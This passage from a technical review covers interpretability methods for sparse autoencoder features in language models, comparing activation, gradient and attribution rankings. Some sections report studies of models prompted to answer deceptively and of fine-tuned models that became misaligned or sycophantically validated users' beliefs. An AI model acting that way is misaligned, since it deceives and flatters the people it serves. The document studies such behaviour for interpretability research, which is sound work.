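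Feature sensitivity doesn't measure any of this, since it only concerns whether a feature is active. A feature with a sensitivity of 0.2 may have a large effect on the model's output for the texts that activate it, or none. Tian and colleagues make little use of how strong an activation is, so a barely active feature counts the same as a strongly active one.

### Why training neglects small but influential features

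An SAE can also fail to learn a weak but influential feature, because ordinary training minimizes squared reconstruction error, which depends on the feature's size and not on its effect on the model's output.

If a feature's decoder direction is at right angles to the existing error, leaving the feature out adds the square of its activation to the squared error. In the earlier two-feature example, leaving out feature A (activation 12) adds 144, while leaving out feature B (activation 0.8) adds only 0.64, even though B contributes four times as much to the "Paris" logit. An SAE has a limited number of features and can use only a few per token, so training favors features like A.

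Two reconstructions can have the same squared error but very different effects on the output. For a stream vector of (3, 4), the reconstructions (3, 3) and (2, 4) both have a squared error of 1. If the output depends only on the second number, (2, 4) preserves the output exactly, while (3, 3) can change it. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves more generally that two reconstructions can have equal error and equally many active features, while each preserves some target better than the other does. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) notes the same mismatch in image models, where SAEs bring out features that help rebuild an image's internal representation but are not necessarily the best ones for classifying the image.

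Training on squared error can also produce many features with little effect. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found a cluster of 593 such features in an ordinary SAE on layer 10 of GPT-2 small. The features' decoder directions all pointed partly away from the direction in which the model's vectors vary most. Braun and colleagues replaced the model's value along that direction with a value from another text, at every token except the first. This barely changed the model's output, and had less effect than the same replacement along any of the other 29 leading directions they tested. The ordinary SAE had reproduced the variation along this direction faithfully because the variation was large. An SAE they trained to preserve the model's output had only 2 features in the same region.

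### Choosing active features by gradient

Olmo and colleagues tried to correct the bias with a gradient SAE, or g-SAE, which they introduced in 2024. It modifies a common design called a TopK SAE, whose encoder computes a value for every feature, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A g-SAE also keeps k features, but it ranks them by

score_i = v_i + β v_i |g · d_i|

Here v_i is the encoder's value for feature i, g is the gradient of the model's next-token loss at the original stream vector, and the constant β weights the second term. Apart from β, that term is the absolute value of the feature's attribution under zero ablation, so features that worsen a prediction count as much as features that improve it.

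For each token, a forward and a backward pass give g, and the formula turns the encoder values and slopes into scores. The scores affect only which features stay active. The k features with the highest scores keep their encoder values v_i as activations, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them.

Olmo and colleagues set β to 100,000, which sounds extreme but offsets very small slopes. The average slopes they measured along g-SAE directions were between 2 and 3 hundred-thousandths, so a typical feature's score is roughly three to four times its encoder value. An invented example with k = 2 shows the effect:

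| Feature | Encoder value | Size of slope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Q | 4.0 | 0.00001 | 8.0 |
| R | 1.5 | 0.00006 | 10.5 |

A TopK SAE keeps P and Q. A g-SAE keeps Q and R, with activations of 4.0 and 1.5, and drops P, the feature with the largest encoder value.

Training still minimizes squared error, but a dropped feature gets no update from that token. The encoder and decoder therefore have to learn to rebuild the vector from directions that affect the loss. Olmo and colleagues used this indirect method because putting the gradient into the training objective tended to be unstable and compute-intensive.

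They ran their main tests on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. To test faithfulness, they passed each SAE's reconstruction to the later layers and measured the relative rise in the model's loss. The g-SAEs raised the loss slightly less than TopK SAEs with equally many active features and had a similar reconstruction error. The advantage held across several sizes of GPT-2. The g-SAEs also had fewer dead features, meaning features that were inactive for five training batches in a row. With 32 active features per token, 34% of g-SAE features were dead, compared with 43% of TopK features.

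In the steering experiment, Olmo and colleagues used the unembedding to find the tokens that each feature's decoder direction promotes most. They then added a fixed multiple of that direction to the residual stream on unrelated texts and measured how much probability those tokens gained. The average gain was more than five times as large for g-SAE features as for TopK features, and other tokens gained less. The strongest features in the two SAEs had similar effects, but the g-SAE's average was higher because fewer of its features had no effect on their associated tokens. Human raters found g-SAE and TopK features about equally interpretable.

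These results fit the idea that gradients help an SAE find influential features, but they don't show that the additional features have small activations. The distribution plots used steering vectors of length 50, which may be far above a feature's natural level. The experiments covered only GPT-2 models and effects on single tokens, so it is unclear whether the features would be better at steering broader behavior.

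Using a g-SAE requires a forward and a backward pass through the later layers, both in training and afterward. Olmo and colleagues saw no significant increase in compute on GPT-2, but this may not hold for much larger models. A g-SAE's activations also depend on more than the stream vector. Because the loss depends on the token that actually comes next, two identical stream vectors can activate different features if different tokens follow them. The gradient can also mislead if the output is flat near the current state but changes further away. Reconstruction error and loss both got worse when β was too large.

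The later GradSAE method (Shu et al.) uses gradients only after the SAE has been trained. This takes less compute than changing how the SAE learns and works with any public SAE, but it cannot recover a feature that the SAE never learned.

### Training on the output itself

A few months before the g-SAE, Braun and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy called end-to-end training. The SAE's reconstruction replaces the stream vector, and the model's later layers run on it. The loss penalizes the total size of the activations and the KL divergence, which measures how far the resulting next-token probabilities are from the original ones. It has no term for reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer, so capturing a large feature that has no effect on the output doesn't lower the loss.

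An SAE could meet this objective by producing vectors that lead to the right output through a different computation. A second version therefore also penalizes differences from the original vectors in all later layers. Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2 small that raised the model's loss by similar amounts:

| Training objective | Active features per token | Features in use | Rise in loss |
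|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

With the same number of active features, both end-to-end versions raised the loss less than 45% as much as the ordinary SAE did, a much larger gain in faithfulness than the g-SAE's. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the ordinary SAE more features or more data did not noticeably close the gap.

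The version trained only on the output has serious drawbacks for measuring influence. Its reconstructions led to quite different vectors in later layers, and training runs with different random seeds produced different features. At layer 6, its reconstructions were on average only 31% as long as the original vectors, excluding the first token. The reconstruction error must therefore be at least 69% as long as the original on average, so most of the vector lies outside the features. Ablating a feature while keeping the error in place tests only a small part of the model's state, and running the model on the reconstruction instead puts it in a state it would not normally reach. The version that also matches later layers gave stable features, and its later vectors were about as accurate as the ordinary SAE's. However, its reconstructions were still only 56% as long as the originals.

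A g-SAE has less of this problem because it still learns to rebuild the original vector. Olmo and colleagues also cite evidence that steering with end-to-end features has less influence than steering with ordinary ones, possibly because end-to-end training uses states outside the model's normal range.

It is also uncertain how much of the end-to-end gain comes from finding neglected features. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs on reconstruction error and added KL divergence to the objective only for the last 25 million tokens. This short phase reduced the rise in loss by 20–50%. With the same data and about half the training time, the method generally matched or beat full end-to-end training, except when only 20 features could be active per token. A rank-two correction to the SAE's weights gave more than half of the benefit, and a correction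 that simple could hardly add many new features. Karvonen concludes that ordinary SAEs already learn meaningful features and share an error that is easy to fix.

Karvonen's fine-tuned SAEs also had mixed results on practical tests. Those with a ReLU encoder got better at representing a known concept with a single feature, but worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier by ablating features. *SAEBench* (2025), the set of tests Karvonen used, warns that small improvements in the balance between sparsity and faithfulness don't necessarily produce better features. The g-SAE's slightly lower loss is an improvement of this kind, so its steering results are stronger evidence that it learns more influential features.

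## What do the output weights show on their own?

Direct logit attribution multiplies a feature's activation by its direct weight on a token. Only the activation depends on the prompt, so a researcher can compute the weights for the whole vocabulary without any input text by multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix. Sorting the weights puts the tokens the feature promotes most at the top and those it suppresses most at the bottom. Researchers often call this method the logit lens.

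Suppose a feature's decoder direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the unembedding vectors are (2, 3) for "ice", (3, 1) for "cold", (1, −1) for "table" and (−2, −1) for "hot". The dot products are 3.6, 2.6, −0.2 and −2.0, so the feature promotes "ice" and "cold" and suppresses "hot".

Liu and Deng describe a feature in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B whose top tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Another feature promotes "your" in several languages. A third promotes both "trusted" and "distrust", so a feature's top tokens can identify a topic without showing which side of it the feature promotes.

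A token list leaves out the feature's activation. In the earlier example, the direct weights of features A and B don't show that A's activation is fifteen times B's, or whether either feature is active on one token in ten or one in a million. The list also omits the responses of later layers and the normalization scale, which varies from prompt to prompt. Dividing by this scale keeps the tokens in the same order but changes how much the feature adds to their logits.

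Long lists of tokens can also be hard to interpret. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) addresses this by fitting an SAE to the unembedding. This splits each token's vector into the average vector, a few learned directions and a residual, so directions that many tokens share can explain a high score. The training objective includes a term for errors in the top token's logit, because two equally large errors in the unembedding can affect the logits very differently.

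### How many features have a coherent token list?

Liu and Deng computed two token lists for every feature in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The first is the decoder–unembedding list described above. The second, the encoder–embedding list, comes from comparing the feature's encoder column with the embedding, the matrix that turns each input token into its first vector. The tokens at the top of this second list are those most likely to activate the feature.

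They started with 23 measures of a list's coherence and kept three that were only moderately correlated:

- **Spelling similarity.** This is the average similarity between pairs of top-10 tokens, based on the number of single-character edits that turn one into the other. "Cold" and "coldest" differ by three edits out of seven characters, for a similarity of 0.57. "Cold" and "ice" score zero.
- **Embedding similarity.** This is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the top-10 tokens, which is high when the model represents the tokens in similar ways.
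- **Entropy of the top 100 scores.** Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread, and it is low when one or a few tokens dominate.

A feature had to pass all three tests to count as "semantic". The spelling test favors lists of variants of one word, so a feature that promotes synonyms with dissimilar spellings can fail.

For decoder–unembedding lists, each cutoff was the median score at the layer two-thirds of the way through the model. On average across layers, 24.01% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 25.62% in Gemma-2-9B. In both Gemma models, the rate was high in the first layers, fell in the middle and rose again toward the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from near zero in the early layers to over 50% in the last.

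These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs. When Liu and Deng moved the cutoffs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, the average for Gemma-2-9B fell from 50.5% to 10.0%. The pattern across layers was much more stable, and its rank correlation with the original was at least 0.95 in all three models. The study is therefore better evidence of where coherent lists occur than of how many features have one.

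Llama's encoder–embedding lists showed the opposite trend. Many were coherent in the first layers, but almost none were after the first third of the model. Early features seem to recognize input tokens, while late features promote output tokens. An early Llama feature with a meaningless output list may still affect the model's output a great deal, because later layers can use what it contributes.

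Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and its features' encoder and decoder vectors are closely aligned. The two kinds of list were therefore similar, and a coherent output list in an early Gemma layer may reflect only the input token that the feature detects.

Liu and Deng also asked a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, whether the top five tokens in a list shared a meaning. Its answers matched their classification in 90–94% of cases, depending on the model and the type of list, but they included only features that had passed all three tests or failed all three, which left out the borderline cases.

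### Does removing a feature affect its top token?

To check whether the lists predict real effects, Liu and Deng ablated 100 flagged features (those that had passed all three tests) at each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each feature on the prompt that activates it most, cut off at the token where its activation peaks, and measured the change in the logit of its top token. For comparison, they then ablated an unflagged feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of nearly the same length. They found a match for 51 to 99 of the 100 features, depending on the layer.

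| Model and layer | Median change, flagged | Median change, unflagged | Pairs where the flagged change was larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 5 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 40 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 30 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 88% |

Across all 16 layers, the flagged feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. Ignoring sign, the median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for flagged features and 0.02 to 0.13 for their partners.

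The comparison favors the flagged features in two ways. First, the measured logit is for the flagged feature's top token, and there is no particular reason to expect its partner to affect that token. Second, Liu and Deng matched the pairs on the length of the decoder direction, not on activation. The flagged feature was at its peak activation, while its partner only had to be active, so the two edits could differ greatly in size. If an SAE's decoder directions all have length one, matching on length controls for nothing. Liu and Deng also measured the change in the whole next-token distribution, and the flagged features again had much larger effects. This measurement avoids the bias from the choice of token but not the bias from the difference in activation.

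The result is also weak evidence about typical inputs because of how the prompts were chosen. If a feature adds 4 to its top token's logit at an activation of 60, it directly adds only about 0.4 at an activation of 6.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu et al., 2026) tested a narrower class of features, each tied to a single token. The paper identified these features from the weights alone, by looking for decoder directions much closer to one token's embedding than to any other's. Ablating them significantly lowered the token's logit in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. Early-layer ablations acted mainly by disrupting later layers, while late-layer ablations changed the output directly.

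Many of the individual effects were small. In a sample of 26,594 features from six models, the most common type was features for content nouns. Ablating one of these lowered its token's logit by 0.063 on average, and only 13% of them changed the logit by more than 0.1. For features tied to numbers, the average drop was 0.52, and 58% changed the logit by more than 0.1. Cho and colleagues selected features and measured effects differently from Liu and Deng, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that a feature can be clearly linked to a token and still have little influence on its logit.

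### Describing a feature by its outputs

Researchers usually describe a feature by showing a language model the texts that activate it most. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with two output-based methods. One gives the language model the feature's decoder–unembedding list. The other sets the feature to a high activation on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose logits change most. These changes include the effects of later layers.

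They tested whether each description could predict what activates the feature and what the feature does. For the first test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the second, they steered the model with the feature and, separately, with two random features. A judge then used the description to try to pick which of the three sets of texts came from steering with the described feature. Random guessing would be right one time in three.

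Descriptions based on activating texts generally did better on the first test and output-based ones on the second, often by wide margins. Combining the sources usually gave the best results on both tests, and for Gemma-2 the combinations beat the best single method by 6–10%. The decoder–unembedding lists worked worst for steering in early layers and improved with depth, as expected if early features act mostly through later layers.

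Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features:

| Relation between descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Each describes a different aspect, and together they give a fuller account | 23% |
| The output description is more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

For example, one feature is active on text about business and competition, while its output promotes the concept of war. Together, these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The comparison covered only descriptions that had passed both tests, so the two kinds of description probably disagree more often among features in general.

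The output lists also helped find inputs for features that seemed never to activate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such "dead" features from Gemma-2 2B and built prompts from the tokens those features promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62% of the features from residual-stream SAEs, but only 9.1% of those from feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start-of-text marker and a single token.

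Output-based descriptions also take two to three orders of magnitude less computation than even a small search for activating texts. However, they work poorly for features that are hard to express in words, such as those that track a token's position. The steering test is also a limited measure of influence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues set the steering strength to change the model's next-token probabilities by a fixed amount, which largely removes differences in how strongly features affect the output. A description can therefore pass the test even if the feature has little influence at its normal activation.

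### Features that change where attention goes

A feature can also influence a prediction by changing which tokens an attention head attends to, and the feature's token list may not show this. Each head multiplies the stream vector at every position by two matrices, producing a query and a key. The attention score for a position and an earlier one is the dot product of the first position's query and the earlier position's key, divided by a constant. Softmax then turns the scores for each query into attention weights.

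Multiplying a decoder direction by the same matrices gives the feature's contribution to the query and the key. If q_i is feature i's query vector, k_j is feature j's key vector and d_head is the number of entries in each, then

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_head

If we ignore normalization, biases and the reconstruction error, the attention score is the sum of z_i z_j s_ij over all pairs of features, where z_i is taken at the later position and z_j at the earlier one.

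Suppose a feature at "is" in "The capital of France is" has an activation of 4, a feature at "France" has an activation of 2, and s_ij is 0.25. Together they add 4 × 2 × 0.25 = 2 to the score for "France". If nothing else contributes to that score and the other four tokens have scores of zero, the attention weight on "France" is 0.65. Ablating the feature at "is" lowers this weight to 0.2.

If attending only to "France" adds 3 to the "Paris" logit, and the other tokens add nothing, the head's contribution falls from 1.95 to 0.6. The feature at "is" therefore has an influence of 1.35 on "Paris" through this head, even if its direct weight on "Paris" is zero. If the feature at "France" were inactive, ablating the feature at "is" would have no effect on this score. The output weights show that two features could interact, but whether they do depends on the prompt.

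Liu and Deng used these weights to look for features with specialized roles in the next layer's attention. For each head, they simulated how every feature, acting as a query, would divide its attention among all the features in the SAE, acting as keys. A feature counts as a query specialist if it gives more than 95% of its attention to ten keys in at least one head. It counts as a key hub if the ten queries that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average.

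By these definitions, 53.8% of features in Gemma-2-9B were query specialists, compared with 9.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. Key hubs made up 6.2% of features in Gemma and 0.9% in Llama. The simulation is unrealistic because each feature competes with thousands of others, most of which would be inactive on any real prompt. It also misses features used only by later attention layers.

Ablations confirmed that the flagged features affect attention. Liu and Deng compared flagged features with unflagged ones, using prompts and pairs chosen much as before. Removing a query specialist changed the head's attention pattern more than removing its unflagged partner in 93–100% of pairs, and the median ratio of the two effects was at least 43 at every layer tested. For key hubs, they measured the effect on average attention from later tokens. The flagged feature had the larger effect in 88–98% of pairs, with median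 ratios of 9 to 37.

The absolute effect of a key hub was small, with a median change of at most 0.3 percentage points of attention at any layer. This is an average over typically 50 to 80 later tokens, so it could hide a large change at one of them. A more serious limitation is that Liu and Deng measured attention, not the model's output, so their results show that these features affect where a head attends, but not how much this changes predictions.

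In Gemma, features without a coherent token list tended to have higher attention scores than features with one, but the two groups overlapped substantially. In early Llama layers, the pattern could reverse, with higher scores for features that recognize particular input tokens. An incoherent token list is therefore only weak evidence that a feature acts through attention.

### Effects through the final normalization

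A feature in the last layer can also have a large effect without directly promoting any token. Normalization divides the stream vector by a scale that grows with the vector's length, so a feature that makes the vector longer shrinks every other contribution to the logits.

Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the unembedding uses only the first. The only tokens are "Mary", with the unembedding vector (2, 0), and "John", with (0, 0). Without the feature, the stream vector is (3, 1), and its root mean square is 2.24. The logit of "Mary" is 6 / 2.24 = 2.68, which gives it a probability of 94%. A feature with an activation of 4 and a direction of (0, 1) changes the vector to (3, 5). The root mean square rises to 4.12, the logit falls to 1.46, and the probability falls to 81%.

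The feature has a direct weight of zero on both tokens, so its direct logit attribution is zero, but its influence on the "Mary" logit is −1.23. A gradient that includes the normalization gives an attribution of −0.86, which has the right sign but is too small in magnitude. Freezing the normalization scale would make the attribution zero again.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found "entropy neurons" in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and several other models. These neurons have large output weights but barely affect the logits directly. In GPT-2 small, the unembedding almost cancels about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and the neurons' output lies almost entirely in those dimensions.

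Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated six entropy neurons and 100 random neurons in GPT-2 small over 25,600 tokens, once normally and once with the normalization scale frozen. Freezing the scale removed a substantial part of the entropy neurons' effect on loss, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for the random neurons.

These neurons mainly change how confident the model is and rarely change its top prediction. When GPT-2 small processed a passage that repeated itself, holding one neuron's activation at or below its earlier average reduced the entropy of the output by up to 70%. The neuron had been making the model less certain, which slightly raises the loss when the model is right but limits it when the model is confidently wrong.

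In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) looked for the same mechanism in an SAE on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They searched for features whose encoder weights lie partly in the ten directions that the unembedding reads most weakly. Only 0.4% of features met their threshold, but three-quarters of these were active on more than 10% of tokens. The features' top tokens were mostly rare strings that the model had barely learned, so the lists didn't help explain what the features do.

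Sun and colleagues then reset the stream along the decoder directions of the most closely aligned features. Some of these edits changed the output's entropy much more than the same edit did for 50 random features. For a pair of features pointing in opposite directions, the effect shrank substantially when the researchers froze the normalization scale. Resetting the stream removes other features' contributions along the direction too, as does the edit whose effect OpenAI's projection-based formula predicts. Other features with similar weights had almost no effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues suggest that some of these features may track a different internal signal linked to the model's tendency to attend heavily to the first token.

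## Does attribution pick out influential features better than activation does?

When researchers remove the top-ranked features and rerun the model, ranking by attribution finds more influential features than ranking by activation. Steering experiments mostly favor attribution too, but they are weaker evidence because of their choice of baselines and their use of language models as judges, and because a feature that can steer an output did not necessarily cause the original one.

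### Removing the top features

Shu and colleagues made the most direct comparison, testing GradSAE on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are phrases from short passages. They used Gemma 2 9B Instruct with an SAE of 131,000 features on layer 9. They kept only questions the model answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. For each question, they ranked features by average attribution over the prompt and, separately, by average activation. They then set the top features on one list to zero at every token and checked whether the model's answer still matched the correct one exactly.

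| Features removed | Accuracy after removing the top features by activation | Accuracy after removing the top features by attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.79% | 80.45% |
| 10 | 91.81% | 51.21% |
| 20 | 85.47% | 39.48% |
| 30 | 75.42% | 37.80% |
| About 51 | 53.42% | 30.58% |

Removing the top 10 features by attribution eliminated almost half of the model's correct answers, about six times as many as removing the top 10 by activation. The top 10 by average activation have a larger total activation than any other 10 features, so the amount of activation removed doesn't explain the difference. Damage from the SAE's reconstruction doesn't explain it either, because removing the lowest-ranked features on either list, with the same reconstruction in place, left accuracy at 98% or higher.

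The two rankings picked mostly different features. At the largest size in the table, 18% of the top features by activation were also top features by attribution. When Shu and colleagues compared different questions about the same passage, the top features overlapped by 90% when ranked by activation and 50% when ranked by attribution. High activations therefore seem to reflect mainly the passage, which makes up most of the prompt, while attribution also depends on the answer.

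Attribution also picked out more influential features than activation in later layers and in another model. With the SAEs on layers 20 and 31, removing the largest set of features left accuracy at 74% and 70% when activation chose the features, but at 9% and 7% when attribution did. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, removing the top 10 features left accuracy at 80% with activation and 58% with attribution.

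GradSAE keeps only features with positive scores, which should support the answer. The activation list can also include features that oppose the answer, and removing those should make the answer more likely. Identifying the sign of a feature's effect is a real benefit of attribution, but the advantage it gives GradSAE means this test doesn't show how well attribution estimates the size of an effect.

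GradSAE also computes its scores from the answer that the test then tries to disrupt. This is reasonable if the aim is to find which features mattered for that answer, because the test compares a first-order estimate with the measured effect of removing the features. The test doesn't show that the same features matter for other questions. Guo and colleagues chose features on one set of prompts and ablated them on another, and attribution still beat most methods based on activation data.

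### Ranking by gradient alone

A high gradient alone doesn't make a feature influential on a given prompt. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features a probe uses with those that affect the model's output. The probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from a model's internal vectors, was a direction w that separates true statements from false ones. The researchers instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively, gave it factual statements, and measured the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False".

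Two rankings of the 16,384 features in a layer-20 SAE shared only 22 of their top 200 features, though this is more than the 2 or so expected by chance. One ranking used |w · d_i|, which is how much the probe's reading changes per unit of the feature's activation. The other used the average size of the feature's output sensitivity at the last token.

Neither ranking takes activation into account. For comparison, Tiwari and colleagues learned a weight for each feature so that the weighted sum of activation times probe alignment reproduced the probe's reading with few features. They then ablated 16 features from each set and counted how often the model switched between "True" and "False":

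| Set of 16 features | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Activation combined with probe alignment | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Highest probe alignment | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest output sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features high in both rankings changed about twice as many answers as removing the features most aligned with the probe, even though it took away less of the stream vector (5.7% of its length, compared with 13.9%). The features a probe can use to read a concept are therefore not necessarily the ones that most influence the model's answer.

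Output sensitivity alone did no better than probe alignment alone. This is expected if many of the most sensitive features are barely active, since ablating them changes little. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) found a similar mismatch in image models, where the feature ranked second by attribution was 146th by sensitivity.

Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the overlap between their two rankings works well because it keeps features that are both active and aligned with the probe. That explanation is doubtful, since neither ranking measures activation, and the correlation between output sensitivity and average activation was only 0.07. Their results show that a good ranking needs more than a gradient. However, they did not test activation alone or activation times gradient, so the results do not show whether attribution beats activation.

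To check whether the result depended on using the same statements for ranking and testing, Tiwari and colleagues also ranked features on half the statements and ablated them on the other half. Ablating features high in both rankings changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe. Without the split, the figures were 10.5% and 5.9%, so the advantage persisted with the split but was somewhat smaller. The main experiments covered one model, one layer and one task.

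In a run with 800 statements, the ablations changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features had made the model more likely to say "True" whether or not that was correct, so ablating them did not make it more honest.

### Steering with the top features

Shu and colleagues also tested whether the top features could steer the model toward a different answer. They took two questions about the same passage and gave the model the first. At every token, they zeroed the first question's top features and inserted the second's. They then checked how often the model gave the second question's answer.

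Attribution did better than activation at steering, but neither method worked well. Both did best with 10 features, when the answer matched exactly in 8.0% of cases for attribution and 4.6% for activation. The F1 scores, which give partial credit for shared words, were 10.21 and 6.69. With a single feature, they were almost equal, at 6.43 and 5.77. Swapping more than 10 features made steering less successful, which Shu and colleagues explain by worse reconstruction. Attribution was therefore much better at finding features that the model needed for its answer than at finding features that could produce a different one.

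Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied steering to broader behaviors in their two case studies. The model trained on inaccurate health information had also become misaligned in other ways, and the other model sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately. In each study, they compared the 100 features that had the largest attribution differences to the 100 whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned model.

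Dupre la Tour and Mossing then steered with each feature in both sets. They pushed the misaligned model away from the feature to see whether the behavior became rarer, and pushed the aligned model toward it to see whether the behavior appeared. GPT-5 graded the new completions. In both studies, more of the attribution features could steer the behavior in each direction, and their average effect was larger. They show the gap in charts, alongside the typical range for random features, but don't state its size.

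The same feature had the largest attribution difference in both studies. Steering with it also increased each behavior more than steering with any other feature tested, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. These are presumably percentage points, at least for misalignment, because the aligned model showed none before steering. The tokens closest to the feature's decoder direction include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and political arguments activate it most. Steering with it produced aggressive and inflammatory text, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

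One explanation is that the two behaviors share an internal cause. Another is that the unwanted completions in both studies were consistently more dramatic in tone than the acceptable ones, and averaging over pairs would not remove that difference. The steering test can't fully separate these explanations, because GPT-5 may grade inflammatory text as misaligned regardless of what produced it. Pairs of completions with the same tone would be a better test.

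### Input scores and output scores

A researcher can also measure a feature's effect on the output by amplifying it on a neutral prompt. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, use this approach to separate features that mainly detect something in the input from features that mainly promote something in the output. They give each feature a score for each role, and both scores start from the 20 tokens with the highest direct weights for the feature.

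The **input score** is based on 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature. It is the fraction of these sentences in which the token with the highest activation is one of the feature's top 20 tokens. If this holds for 45 of 60 sentences, the score is 0.75.

To compute the **output score**, they run the model on the prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by 10 times the largest activation at that layer. They find the feature's top-20 token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions and calculate

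P = (1 − r / V) p

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. The rank has little effect in practice. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the factor in parentheses is still 0.9996 at rank 100, so the score is close to the increase in the token's probability.

Arad and colleagues computed input and output scores for 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Most features scored near zero on at least one measure, and only a few scored high on both. High input scores were typical of the first half of the model and high output scores of the last third, while features in between tended to score low on both. A layer-8 feature for "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing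 from the word "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fairly coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

Filtering by output score improved steering. Arad and colleagues steered with each feature on 50 short prompts and counted how many of the feature's top 20 tokens appeared in the next 20 tokens. This count averaged 0.5–0.6 for all features and 1.1–1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no gain. Part of the improvement came from dropping early layers, because features in later layers averaged about 0.8 even before filtering by score.

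This test is partly circular because the output score measures whether amplifying a feature makes its top tokens more likely, and the test counts how often those tokens appear when the feature is amplified.

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, gives more independent evidence. It pairs each concept with one SAE feature, and a language model grades the steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. Arad and colleagues ran the benchmark on Gemma-2-9B:

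| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE steering, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE steering, rerun by Arad and colleagues without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE steering, features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report that their filtered results are a two- to threefold improvement over the original ones. Compared with their own unfiltered run, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered averages cover only the concepts whose features passed the filter, while the results for other methods cover all concepts. If the included concepts are easier to steer toward, the comparison favors SAEs.

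Other selection methods may work better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, amplify a feature and measure the change in the average log-probability of the model's most likely tokens. They report that selecting features by this measure gave steering scores 52.52% higher than selecting them by output score, averaged over three models. However, they tested several subsets of features and kept the one that steered best for each SAE, which may have inflated the gain.

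These results favor measuring effects on the output over measuring activations, but they don't test attribution. The output score uses an intervention instead of a gradient, and it doesn't depend on how active the feature is on a particular prompt. Computing it takes about 6 seconds per feature on one GPU, so scoring an SAE with 2 million features would take about 139 days.

### How strong is the activation baseline?

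Average activation, the baseline in the GradSAE test, is a weak baseline because it favors features that are always active. Suppose one feature has an activation of 50 on every prompt, and another has an activation of 8 on the current prompt and zero on nearly all others. Average activation ranks the first feature higher, even though its activation doesn't distinguish the current prompt from any other. Subtracting each feature's usual activation would rank the second feature higher without using gradients. Shu and colleagues did not test this baseline.

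The baseline in the OpenAI study finds features whose activations differ between two models, but many of these differences may have nothing to do with the unwanted behavior. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect it to do even worse when fine-tuning changes a model in many ways. Their attribution method compares an unwanted completion with an acceptable one from the same model. An activation baseline could make the same comparison, but only on the tokens of the completions, because the activations on the shared prompt are identical. The study did not include such a baseline, so some of attribution's advantage may come from better comparison data.

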